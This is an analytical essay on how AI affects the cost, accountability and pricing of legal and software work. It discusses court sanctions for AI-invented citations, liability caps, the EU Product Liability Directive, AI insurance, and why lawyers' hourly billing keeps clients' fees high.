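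Yet the largest firms remain very profitable. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports operating margins of 24 percent at TCS and 21 percent at Infosys in the quarter to September. *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that TCS has AI revenue of $3.1 billion a year, but that its total revenue grew only 0.5 percent from the previous quarter. *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (Business Today, 2026) raises the question of whether the AI work is new business or is replacing older services. Since total revenue is almost flat, much of it is probably replacement. Clients are still paying these firms to do work with AI that the clients could in principle do with AI themselves.

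## Who answers for the mistakes

A company that pays an Indian IT firm for work it could do with AI gets a supplier it can hold to a contract. If the supplier's payroll program underpays people, the company can demand a fix and sue if the supplier doesn't provide one. It can't sue a language model, which owns nothing and isn't a legal person. It could sue the model's developer, but it has usually agreed to terms that severely limit what it can claim.

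### What accountability does for a buyer

When a producer has to pay for its mistakes, the buyer gets compensation for at least some of the harm, and the producer has a reason to check its work. A buyer who can't judge the work can also more easily trust a producer that is willing to pay for its mistakes.

All of this depends on the producer having enough to lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when people or firms own less than the harm they might cause. Suppose an online legal service sells a document with a 1 percent chance of an error that would cost the client $50,000. A $100 check would halve that chance, cutting the expected loss by $250. A service that can pay the full $50,000 will do the check. But a service that owns only $10,000 can't lose more than that, so the check saves it only $50 on average, and it does better to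 skip it. Checking pays only if the service owns at least $20,000.

This example assumes strict liability, under which the service pays for every error, however careful it was. Lawyers usually owe damages only for negligence. If the check counts as reasonable care, a service that does it owes nothing for the errors that remain. The check then removes the whole expected payment of $100, so it becomes worthwhile at $10,000 instead of $20,000. Shavell also found that negligence rules give people with few assets a better reason to be careful. But under these rules the client bears the loss from any error that a careful producer misses.

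A disclaimer limits how much a customer can recover, much as a defendant's lack of money does. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms limited its liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Under those terms, a customer paying $20 a month could claim at most $240 for a mistake that cost them $50,000.

Trust matters more now that AI makes everyone's work look competent. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of an online labour market where written applications almost stopped predicting who would complete a job successfully once language models arrived. In a simulation without that signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

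A promise to pay for mistakes can replace the lost signal. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of jobs. A careful firm catches nine in ten of these mistakes and a careless one catches half, so serious mistakes reach clients in 1 percent of the careful firm's jobs and 5 percent of the careless firm's. If both firms promise $10,000 for each mistake that reaches a client, the promise costs the careful firm an average of $100 per job and the careless firm $500. If clients will pay $300 extra for the promise, only the careful firm can profit from making it.

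But clients can't always prove that the firm was at fault. Bauer assumes that in legal research they can do so only half the time, so the promise costs the two firms $50 and $250. Both can then profit, and clients can no longer tell them apart. Promising $20,000 would solve this, but American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the actual loss. Bauer concludes that these firms should make their faults easier to prove, for example by keeping detailed logs. His numbers are illustrative and don't come from real markets, but the advice suits AI well because software can record every step it takes, which people rarely do.

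### One filing, from ChatGPT to the fine

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal cases, but the firm's research subscription covered few of them, so he asked ChatGPT for some. Schwartz couldn't appear in the federal court hearing the suit, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca hadn't read the cases it cited, at least six of which didn't exist.

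Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. When the judge, Kevin Castel, asked for copies, the two lawyers who had cited them handed in texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. They also had to write to their client and each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion.

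Castel could fine them because a lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. An Oregon appeals court, quoted by Law & Crime, reasoned that the lawyer who signs the final brief vouches for its citations, whether an associate or a computer wrote the first draft.

A mistake can also pass through more people. *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes an immigration firm whose briefs were written by law graduates without a licence. The firm banned AI and told the graduates to check their citations, but one of them probably used AI anyway. Mike Sethi, whose name was on the briefs, reviewed them but didn't normally check citations, and no licensed lawyer read the cited cases. The government's lawyers didn't flag the invented cases either.

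When the firm noticed, it called the invented cases typing errors and offered real cases with similar names, but these didn't support its points. At the hearing another lawyer, William Rounds, denied three times that anyone had used AI. The court suspended both lawyers from practising before it for six months, mainly because of these false statements. It held that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a brief that cites invented cases, however they prepared it. The clients, who were seeking asylum, won their case anyway.

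### What the sanctions deter, and whom they compensate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

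The number of court cases involving invented citations may have peaked. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better AI. Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions. His database also doesn't measure how common invented citations are, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a court noticing a problem. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

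As of October 2026, the largest American monetary penalty in the database came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Three briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. The judge ordered two lawyers to pay about $110,000 and permanently dismissed their client's claims for $12 million, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. The judge thought the client had probably used the AI herself.

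Of the total, $15,500 was a fine. The federal judge used a scale that Oregon's appeals court had already set, under which an invented case costs a lawyer $500, and a made-up quotation or false statement of law costs $1,000. *Oregon AI Sanction*, by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reports that the other $94,704 was for the opponents' legal fees. The judge added the fees partly because a lawyer might treat the fixed fines as an acceptable cost of doing business.

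That worry is reasonable for some errors but not for others. Checking whether a case exists takes about a minute, or $6 of a lawyer's time at Clio's average rate for civil litigation. A $500 fine makes the check worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above about 1.2 percent. But checking whether the case supports the argument may take half an hour, or $184. Even with a fine of $1,000 per false statement of law, the lawyer saves money by skipping that check unless courts catch more than 18 percent of such errors.

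Courts are much less likely to notice these subtler errors. Hicks describes tests in which even the best models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with such a fault looks normal and may cite only real cases. The Ninth Circuit warned that inaccurate accounts of real cases may be more dangerous in the long run than invented cases.

Courts could also check for invented citations themselves instead of relying on lawyers' fear of punishment. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, runs a free service that compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million in its database. A court could run every new brief through such a tool and return any brief containing citations the tool can't find, before the other side spends money answering it.

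Fines and fee awards also do nothing for the client, because fines go to the court and fee awards go to the opponent. The client can even bear the worst of the punishment. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, after a lawyer repeatedly filed false citations, federal judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a trial, according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation*.

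A client in that position can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but usually has to prove that competent work would have won the case. Suppose a careless concession cut a client's chance of winning $200,000 from 40 percent to 20 percent. The mistake cost the client $40,000 on average, but the client would probably have lost anyway, so under the usual American rule the lawyer owes nothing. Human lawyers are therefore much less accountable for subtle mistakes than people who defend them against AI tend to assume.

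Some lawyers can't pay either. In November 2026 Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, who had cited four invented cases and neglected several clients, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). Wilson owed more than $647,000, including a $625,000 malpractice judgment won by a couple whose roof dispute she had mishandled. By March 2026 she had paid none of it. Most American states don't require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so a licence doesn't guarantee that a client will be compensated.

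The threat of losing a licence can still work on someone with no money. A lawyer earning the median wage would lose about $80,000 in six months without work, 32 times the $2,500 that the Ninth Circuit fined each lawyer. Punishment by one court can also lead to punishment elsewhere. *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (Mullane, 2026) explains that the Board of Immigration Appeals responded by suspending Sethi from the immigration courts too, where such a lawyer does most of his work. In another case, both sides filed invented citations, and the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

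Courts are more lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon firm that filed two invented citations, promptly admitted it and took steps that satisfied the court. This leniency is sensible because lawyers who expect ruin for every mistake have a strong reason to hide their mistakes.

### Work that lawyers may hand over, and work that only they may do

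The legal profession held lawyers responsible for work they delegate long before ChatGPT. In 2008 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 08-451 on outsourcing, which was then growing in India. The opinion allows a lawyer to send legal work to other people, including people without an American licence, as long as the lawyer chooses them carefully, supervises them, protects the client's secrets and still provides competent service. The malpractice suit against McDermott over documents that temporary lawyers had reviewed relied on the same principle.

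The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies these duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's risks or consult someone who does, and they must carefully review anything they use in court. Managers must set clear policies. Lawyers also need the client's informed consent before entering case information into a tool that learns from what users type and could reveal it to others. ABA opinions don't bind anyone by themselves, but they interpret model rules that most states have adopted in some form.

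According to Vaquill's summary of Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, so the lawyer doesn't have to repeat all of the machine's work. If a tool proves reliable for a certain kind of contract, a lawyer could in principle check much less, as lawyers already do with document review. So the ABA's position rules out removing the lawyer, but not cutting the work from twenty hours to two.

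The rules on unauthorised practice are a bigger obstacle, because they can prevent a company from selling legal advice without a lawyer. Consumers usually can't judge the advice themselves, and licensing lets the state revoke the licence of someone who advises them badly. But the rules also stop people from giving help that almost anyone could provide.

New York lets people answer a debt lawsuit by ticking boxes on a form. One box is for "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long to sue. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers to explain the form, and asked a federal court to declare that this was protected speech. The court agreed, but an appeals court struck down the ruling because the judge had used the wrong legal test, according to Curl and colleagues. LegalZoom, which helps people prepare legal documents online, has faced suits over unauthorised practice in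 Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey.

It is unclear how these rules apply to AI. Some scholars argue that only a person can practise law, or that an AI merely provides information, as a printed guide does. New York's bar association has warned that chatbots "hover on the line". In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence when it helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled.

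Regulators can also act against false advertising without having to decide what counts as legal practice. DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and in 2025 it finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

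For a debt defendant who would otherwise have no help, requiring a company to test its product, carry insurance and pay for its errors seems better than a ban. These requirements would protect the defendant and still let them answer the lawsuit, whereas a ban prevents bad advice by leaving them without any advice. Utah and Arizona have relaxed their rules on who may own legal businesses and offer legal services, though under supervision.

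### Why software has no malpractice

In the 1970s, the National Cash Register Company sold Chatlos Systems a $46,020 computer system that was supposed to perform six functions. Only payroll worked. Chatlos sued and asked a federal court to recognise a new wrong of "computer malpractice". The court refused in 1979, reasoning that technical complexity and importance to business don't justify greater liability.

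Most American courts have since agreed. They can measure a lawyer's conduct against the standards of a licensed profession, but software engineering has no general licence and no single accepted way of working. In many states, people also can't sue for negligence if they have lost only money, because courts expect businesses to allocate that risk in their contracts. There are exceptions, such as a 1989 federal appeals court decision upholding a verdict that held the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to a professional standard when it helped a client choose a computer system.

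Chatlos eventually won about $202,000 under its contract, the difference in value between the system it was promised and the one it got. But the courts upheld a clause that excluded further losses, such as lost profits. Software contracts today usually also cap damages, often at a year's fees. With that cap, if a payroll system costs $60,000 a year and an error costs the client $400,000, the client bears at least $340,000, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

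Employers give up even less accountability when they replace their own engineers. When a developer makes an expensive mistake, the company pays for it and almost never recovers the money from the developer. It can dismiss the developer, which gives people a reason to be careful, but it can also stop using a bad model. So for software that a company writes for its own use, accountability is a weak objection to the cost argument. The objection is much stronger for outside lawyers, who owe their clients damages for negligence.

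The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon make software producers more accountable. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The producer has to compensate people for certain kinds of harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless, and it can't use its terms of use to escape liability. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult for the injured person to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The producer also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by a lack of security updates.

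EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products put on the market after that date. If a country is late, its residents generally can't use the directive directly against a private company, so they have to rely on the older law until the new one passes.

The directive covers less than it first appears to, because only people can claim, not companies, and only for some kinds of harm.

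| What goes wrong | Under a typical American contract | Under the new EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A payroll program underpays a company's staff, and the company has to pay penalties | The company can claim up to the cap | Not covered, because the loss is only financial |
| Faulty shop software confirms an insulin order that the pharmacy can't fill, and the patient falls ill | The cap doesn't bind the patient, who can sue for negligence | Probably covered, if the software was defective |
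| A program deletes a family's photographs | The family can claim up to the cap, often very little | Covered, though mainly for the cost of restoring the data |
| A program deletes a company's customer records | The company can claim up to the cap | Not covered, because the data were for professional use |

Most of what lawyers and business software engineers produce can cause only financial loss, so the directive will hardly affect it. The European Commission also proposed a law to make it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

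### Firms and insurers behind the machine

Companies already answer for work that no professional has approved, which counts against the common claim that accountability requires a human professional. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$810, including interest and fees. To be compensated, he needed only a company that he could identify and that had money.

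Deloitte Australia charged the government about A$440,000 for a report on the country's welfare compliance system. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a revised version in October 2025 that it had used an OpenAI model, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

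The department got money back without having to prove which consultant had been careless. But it had published the report without noticing the errors, which a university researcher found. A buyer can demand a refund only for errors that somebody discovers, so a firm's promise is worth less when the work is hard to check.

AI developers could also take responsibility for their models' work. Several already protect business customers against copyright claims over what the models write, but developers are unlikely to accept unlimited liability for legal advice at today's prices. If a brief costs $4 in computing and carries a 0.5 percent chance of a $50,000 loss, a developer that covered the loss would have to charge about $254, more than 60 times the computing cost. That is still a small fraction of the lawyer's $7,360, so developer liability is a serious alternative to human responsibility.

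Insurers could carry the risk instead, but many are wary. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability and other policies that would apply to almost any use of AI. A law or software firm therefore can't assume that its insurer will pay for an AI's mistake without first checking its policy. Other insurers see a business opportunity in covering AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla started selling similar cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London.

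Insurers have reason to be cautious because many customers may use the same model and be harmed by the same mistake at once, which rarely happens with human lawyers. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 0.5 percent chance of losing $50,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, it will usually pay 36 to 64 claims, or $1.8 million to $3.2 million. But if a single flaw in a popular model causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $500 million about once in 200 years. The average is $2.5 million a year in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer and leave its customers with nothing.

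Better AI would make insurance cheaper. If the chance of a serious error fell tenfold, the average loss per brief would fall from $250 to $25. Insurers would also have years of claims to base their prices on. But the problem of shared flaws would remain, so insurers would probably still limit how much risk they take on from any one model.

### Signing without control

Keeping a person in charge can also protect the company. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with machines, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even with little control over what it did, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot suddenly disconnected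 and left the pilots to work out what was happening. Public accounts mostly blamed the pilots.

Law and software firms could easily create the same situation. A proper check of the brief from the earlier example takes 5.4 hours. If a firm gives a junior lawyer half an hour to approve it, the junior can't find most of the errors but takes responsibility for all of them by signing. The client gets someone to blame but very little extra protection, and the firm saves nearly five hours of work on every brief.

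The lawyer sanctions have mostly avoided this so far. The Ninth Circuit suspended the two lawyers who could have ordered a proper check, not the graduate who probably used the AI. Federal rules also normally make a law firm share responsibility when one of its lawyers signs a bad filing, as happened in *Mata*. The closest thing to a crumple zone is Timothy Murphy, the second lawyer in the winery case, who had to pay about $14,000 although he told reporters that he hadn't written, reviewed or signed the briefs. But Murphy could have overseen the work. He had agreed to act as local counsel, which requires meaningful participation, and the judge found that he had chosen not to oversee it.

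Signers may also lose the skill to catch mistakes. Bauer cites a study of experienced doctors who looked for growths in the colon. After they had used AI for a while, they found growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent. Other researchers dispute that AI caused the drop.

In Bauer's model, skill fades over time and people regain it only by seeing the AI fail, so the better the AI gets, the more cases they have to work through themselves to stay competent. For software development, Bauer assumes that the AI fails 30 percent of the time and puts the necessary share of cases at 75 percent. With the same assumptions about learning and forgetting, a failure rate of 3 percent would raise that share to 97 percent, and the AI would save almost no work.

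This conclusion is too pessimistic, because people can also learn from staged failures, such as known mistakes that a firm adds to the work they review to test them. The firm can then show clients how many mistakes the reviewers caught, which is better evidence of real control than a signature.

For most business work, a firm with enough money, insurance and good records can answer for a machine's mistakes at least as well as an individual professional can. The case for a licensed person is strongest where money can't repair the harm. If the asylum seekers in the Ninth Circuit case had lost because of an invented citation, for example, the government could have deported them to the country they had fled.

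## Why cheaper production need not lower the client's bill

Suppose a law firm takes full responsibility for its AI's work and still saves money. In the earlier example, AI cut a lawyer's work on a brief from twenty hours to an average of 9.4, and the cost of that work from $7,360 to about $3,460.

The client's bill may not fall as much as the cost of production. An hourly bill at the old rate would drop to $3,460, but a firm that charges a fixed fee could keep it at $7,360 until a competitor undercut it. And if the opponent has the same AI and files twice as much, the client may need two briefs, which brings total spending back to almost $7,000. The cost argument covers only the cost of production, but the buyer cares about the price and total spending.

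Curl and colleagues argue that advanced AI won't, by default, get clients the results they want for less money. Regulation keeps cheap providers out of the market. Opponents use the same tools, so each side has to do more work to get the same result. And judges, lawyers and clients can read and decide only so fast. Curl and colleagues expect a very different outcome if courts and regulators change their rules.

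### Why legal fees exceed the cost of the work

In a competitive market, a firm whose costs halve soon has to cut its price, because a rival will. The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued that competition works badly in law. In *The Price of Law* (2000), Hadfield considers the usual explanations for high fees, which blame lawyers' vices, the cost of their training or their monopoly. She finds some truth in each but thinks none is convincing. For example, if training is expensive because law is complicated, the complexity still needs explaining.

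Hadfield's own explanation is partly that clients can't tell how many hours of work a problem needs, much as car owners can't tell how many parts need replacing (Longreads, *What Lawyers Have in Common with Auto Mechanics and Dentists*, 2014). A client billed for twenty hours may not know that ten would now be enough.

Clients also have good reason to keep paying once a case has started. Suppose a client has spent $60,000 on a $100,000 claim and has an even chance of winning. Another $20,000 of work would raise the chance to 75 percent. That adds $25,000 to the claim's expected value, so the client should pay for the work, even though a 75 percent chance of $100,000 would not have justified spending $80,000 at the outset.

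Hadfield also stresses the high returns to specialisation and skill. In a $50 million dispute, a lawyer who raises the chance of winning by two percentage points is worth an extra $1 million to the client, however few hours the work takes. Companies can outbid individuals for such lawyers. Cheaper drafting won't reduce this premium unless AI also narrows the gap between the best lawyers and ordinary ones. AI might do so, since the weakest students gained most in the trial with GPT-4.

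At the cheap end of the market, the problem is mostly overhead. Most states restrict who can share in legal fees, which keeps out investors who aren't lawyers. Hadfield argues that large businesses with shared billing, marketing and administration could provide legal services for $30–50 an hour instead of the $260 that clients paid in 2017. AI could help without writing briefs. The lawyers in that study collected payment for 1.6 hours a day, or $416. If AI did enough of their administration to let them collect for 3.2 hours, they could earn the same at $130 an hour.

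Hadfield (2019), in *More Markets, More Justice*, argues that competition can make law simpler and cheaper. Arizona has gone furthest in allowing competition, by removing its limits on who may own law firms. According to Curl and colleagues, the number of businesses authorised under the new rules grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah tightened its similar programme, and the number of authorised businesses there fell from 39 to 11, although the regulator had received only 20 complaints in total.

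### The arms race in numbers

The economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests shows how opponents can use up the savings from cheaper work. Suppose two former business partners both claim the same $200,000 from a joint account. Each pays $500 for every page of legal argument they file, and each partner's chance of winning equals their share of all the pages filed.

Call the stake V, the cost of a page c, and the number of pages x for the first partner and y for the second. On average, the first partner gains:

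V × x / (x + y) − c × x

The first partner should keep adding pages until one more costs as much as it brings in. An extra page raises the chance of winning by y / (x + y)², so the partner stops when:

V × y / (x + y)² = c

The second partner faces the same choice, so both file the same number of pages. Setting y equal to x gives V / (4x) = c, or x = V / (4c). Each partner therefore files 100 pages and spends c × V / (4c), which is V / 4, or $50,000. Because c cancels out, if AI halves the cost of a page, each partner files twice as many pages and still spends $50,000.

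| Cost of a page | Pages filed | Spending by each partner | Chance of winning | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 for both | 100 each | $50,000 | 50% each | $50,000 each |
| $250 for the first, $500 for the second | 178 and 89 | $44,400 | 67% and 33% | $88,900 and $22,200 |
| $250 for both | 200 each | $50,000 | 50% each | $50,000 each |

The middle row shows why both partners adopt AI anyway. A partner who adopts it alone wins two times in three and gains $38,900 on average. The other partner then gains $27,800 by adopting it too. If the tool costs each of them $5,000 to set up, adopting it is still the better choice whatever the other does, but both end up $5,000 worse off than if neither had adopted it.

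### Where the arms race stops

Most judges would say that the facts of a case matter much more than the number of pages. If so, each partner spends less, but the amount still doesn't depend on the cost of a page. For example, if effort decides only a fifth of the outcome and the facts decide the rest, each partner spends $10,000 instead of $50,000.

Cheaper production does lower the bill when the parties can't keep adding work. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a page to $50. Without a limit, each partner would file 1,000 pages and still spend $50,000. If the court allows only 100 pages, each spends $5,000 and has the same chance of winning as before. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that courts often set strict page limits. But the partners may spend some of what they save on more research or expert witnesses, so a page limit alone may not be enough to keep the bill down.

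Judges can limit other kinds of work too. American federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, paid by both parties, so that each side has less need to hire its own. They can also appoint a "special master", an outsider who manages the exchange of evidence and settles disputes about it. Curl and colleagues recommend wider use of both.

The calculation also assumes that the partners fight to the end. They could settle on the first day, split the $200,000 and save $100,000 in costs between them. Many disputes end in a settlement, though often only after both sides have spent a lot to improve their bargaining position.

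Much legal work has no opponent. A will that costs $100 instead of $1,000 saves the client $900, because nobody has to respond to it with better legal work. The same is true of a standard lease that both sides want to sign quickly.

Negotiated contracts are somewhere in between. Each side tries to get better terms, but a good contract can also make the deal more valuable for both. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016. The legal scholar John Coates attributes the growth to new legal risks that the longer contracts address. Other scholars argue that German contracts work about as well with fewer words. If Coates is right, the extra pages helped clients manage those risks.

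### What happened when evidence went digital

Before an American trial, each side can demand documents from the other in a process called discovery. Computers made those documents much easier to search, which could have made discovery much cheaper, but they also left companies with far more documents to search.

Each side in a lawsuit can use discovery to wear the other down. One side can demand more documents than it needs, because the other has to pay to find them. The other can hand over so many documents that the useful ones are hard to find. These tactics are older than email. Curl and colleagues cite a case in which one side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them unpleasant to read. Lawyers who bill by the hour also earn more when there is more to review.

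Discovery still accounts for about a third to a half of the cost of a lawsuit that uses it. Among Fortune 200 companies, the average cost per company of litigating cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than a thousand pages for each page shown at trial.

Curl and colleagues warn that this evidence is too limited to show what digitisation caused. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter from 2000 to 2008, so the 74 percent increase in the companies' costs was about 39 percent in real terms. The companies may also have faced more or bigger lawsuits. And defence lawyers have an interest in making discovery look wasteful, because their clients usually hold most of the documents. The figures are good evidence that a much better way to search documents didn't make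 big lawsuits cheap, but they can't show that it made them more expensive.

Court rules may have contributed, because federal rules require discovery to be proportionate to the needs of the case. If reviewing a document costs $1, a judge might refuse a request for a million documents in a $2 million lawsuit. At 10 cents a document, the review costs $100,000 and the same request looks much more reasonable. AI could lower the cost again, and judges might then allow even broader requests.

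### Cheaper software and how much of it people buy

Software usually has no opponent who cancels out its value, but total spending on it can still rise when it gets cheaper, because buyers want more of it. If the price falls by 10 percent and a client buys about 11 percent more, the client's bill stays the same, since 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. If the client buys more than that, the bill goes up.

Suppose a company has ten possible software projects. The best is worth $100,000 to it, the next $90,000, and so on down to $10,000. It builds every project that is worth more than it costs.

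| Price of a project | Projects built | Total spending | Value to the company | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | 3 | $225,000 | $270,000 | $45,000 |
| $45,000 | 6 | $270,000 | $450,000 | $180,000 |
| $15,000 | 9 | $135,000 | $540,000 | $405,000 |

The first price cut raises the company's software bill by a fifth, and the second halves it because the company is running out of useful projects. The bill alone is a poor measure of the benefit, since the first cut quadrupled the company's gain even though the bill rose. The two business partners, by contrast, gained nothing from the extra pages.

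It isn't clear which row describes today's software market. The company that set out to double its engineers' output used the time it saved to produce more code rather than to employ fewer engineers. But clients of the Indian IT firms have been demanding lower prices as AI makes the work cheaper, and the firms' revenue is expected to fall slightly. The clients don't seem to be buying enough extra work from the firms to make up for the lower prices, though some may be doing more of the work themselves.

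Software companies can also end up in an arms race. If two online shops both use AI to add features, perhaps neither will gain any customers. But their customers still get better shops, whereas clients gain little when both sides in a lawsuit file longer briefs.

### Who has kept the savings so far

Large American law firms haven't become cheaper. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that revenue at more than 140 of them rose 12.4 percent in that period, while the hours their lawyers worked rose 4.8 percent. Revenue per hour therefore rose about 7 percent. Hourly rates also rose about 7 percent in the first quarter, according to Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026). Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) reports that rates rose steeply again in the second quarter and that profit grew faster than revenue.

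Some of this money goes to the companies that sell AI to law firms. The firms' overhead rose 8.3 percent in the first quarter, partly because of spending on AI, according to The Law Reporters' *Rising Expenses, AI Investments Offset Strong Demand and Billing Rate Growth* (2026).

AI may be saving lawyers time even though fees are rising. Part of the extra demand for lawyers comes from the AI boom itself, because companies need legal work done when they build data centres and raise money. Without AI tools, the same work might have cost clients even more. But clients haven't seen the large drop in fees that the cost argument leads people to expect.

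One reason is that about 90 percent of the money companies spend on outside lawyers still goes through standard hourly billing, according to LawSites' *Legal Tech Spending Surges 9.7% as Firms Race to Integrate AI* (2026), which summarises a report by Thomson Reuters and Georgetown University. A firm that earns $7,360 from twenty hours' work on a brief would have to charge $783 an hour to earn the same from 9.4 hours. According to the report, clients would probably not accept a $2,000 hourly rate for a junior lawyer, even one who did ten hours' work in that hour.

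Fixed fees would avoid this problem, but companies and their law firms are each waiting for the other to act first. Companies want firms to propose new prices that reflect AI's savings. Firms complain that purchasing departments divide any fixed fee by the expected hours and compare the result with last year's hourly rates. Most clients don't know whether their firms use AI.

Firms can also save time without reducing the bill. On average, clients pay for 85.6 percent of the value of junior lawyers' work, because firms write off the rest. Suppose a junior records 100 hours and the firm bills 86. If AI saves the 14 hours that the firm would have written off, the client still pays for 86 hours.

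Small and midsized firms show a similar pattern. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes billing data from more than 60,000 of them. In the first half of 2026, 47.7 percent billed only by the hour, up slightly from a year earlier, and fixed fees fell from 16 to 15 percent of all invoices. Hourly rates mostly stayed the same, but monthly billings rose 5 to 8 percent because firms charged for more of the time they recorded. The largest firms in the data billed nearly 12 percent more hours while recording slightly fewer.

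The type of work largely determines how these firms charge. Fixed fees made up 87.7 percent of invoices at traffic firms and 64 percent at immigration firms, but only 6.7 percent in civil litigation. A lawyer can predict how long a speeding ticket will take, but the time a lawsuit takes depends on what the opponent does, which the lawyer can't predict. So fixed fees are most common where the arms race between opponents is weakest. In these areas, competition could eventually lead firms to pass AI's savings on to clients, if clients can compare prices.

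Britain may be moving away from hourly billing faster. LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026) reports that firms there charge fixed or value-based fees for a growing share of their work.

Big clients have started to demand a share of the savings from AI. Citigroup now asks firms bidding for its work to explain how much AI saves them, and Morgan Stanley is moving much of its work to competitive bidding and alternatives to hourly fees, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). Citigroup's head of legal affairs expects the cost per deal to fall sharply and thinks the new arrangements could be in place within a year, according to 金融界's *摩根士丹利和花旗要求律所降费 分享AI带来的效益* (2026). These demands became public only in September 2026, so it is too early to expect much effect on the figures.

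So far, some clients are disappointed. The chief lawyer of Compass Group, a catering company, said its legal spending on acquisitions hadn't fallen enough, even though its law firms had invested heavily in AI (Legal Futures, *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs*, 2026). A senior lawyer at Lloyds Banking Group asked how clients could keep justifying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do work that AI could do for a fraction of the cost.

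A company can also do the work in-house. In an HSBC survey of 100 British law firms, 60 percent named clients doing more work in-house as a cause of disruption (Harris-Davison, 2026, *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI*). If an in-house lawyer costs $154 an hour, twice the median hourly wage of American lawyers, 9.4 hours of work on a brief costs about $1,450. The company keeps the whole saving, and its law firm has to compete with that cost even if no other firm cuts its fees.

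This option suits large companies with enough routine work to keep their own lawyers busy, but it is much less useful for someone who needs a lawyer once in ten years. AI can also raise the bill for a client who tries to do part of the work alone. The head of one British firm told Harris-Davison that some clients bring AI-generated strategies to meetings, and that the lawyer then has to spend time advising against them.

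### When people who had no lawyer can file

Even if AI doesn't reduce total spending on law, people may get more for their money. This matters most for people who had no legal help. A debt defendant who used to lose by default and can now file a sound answer for a few dollars is better off, even if the average lawyer charges as much as before.

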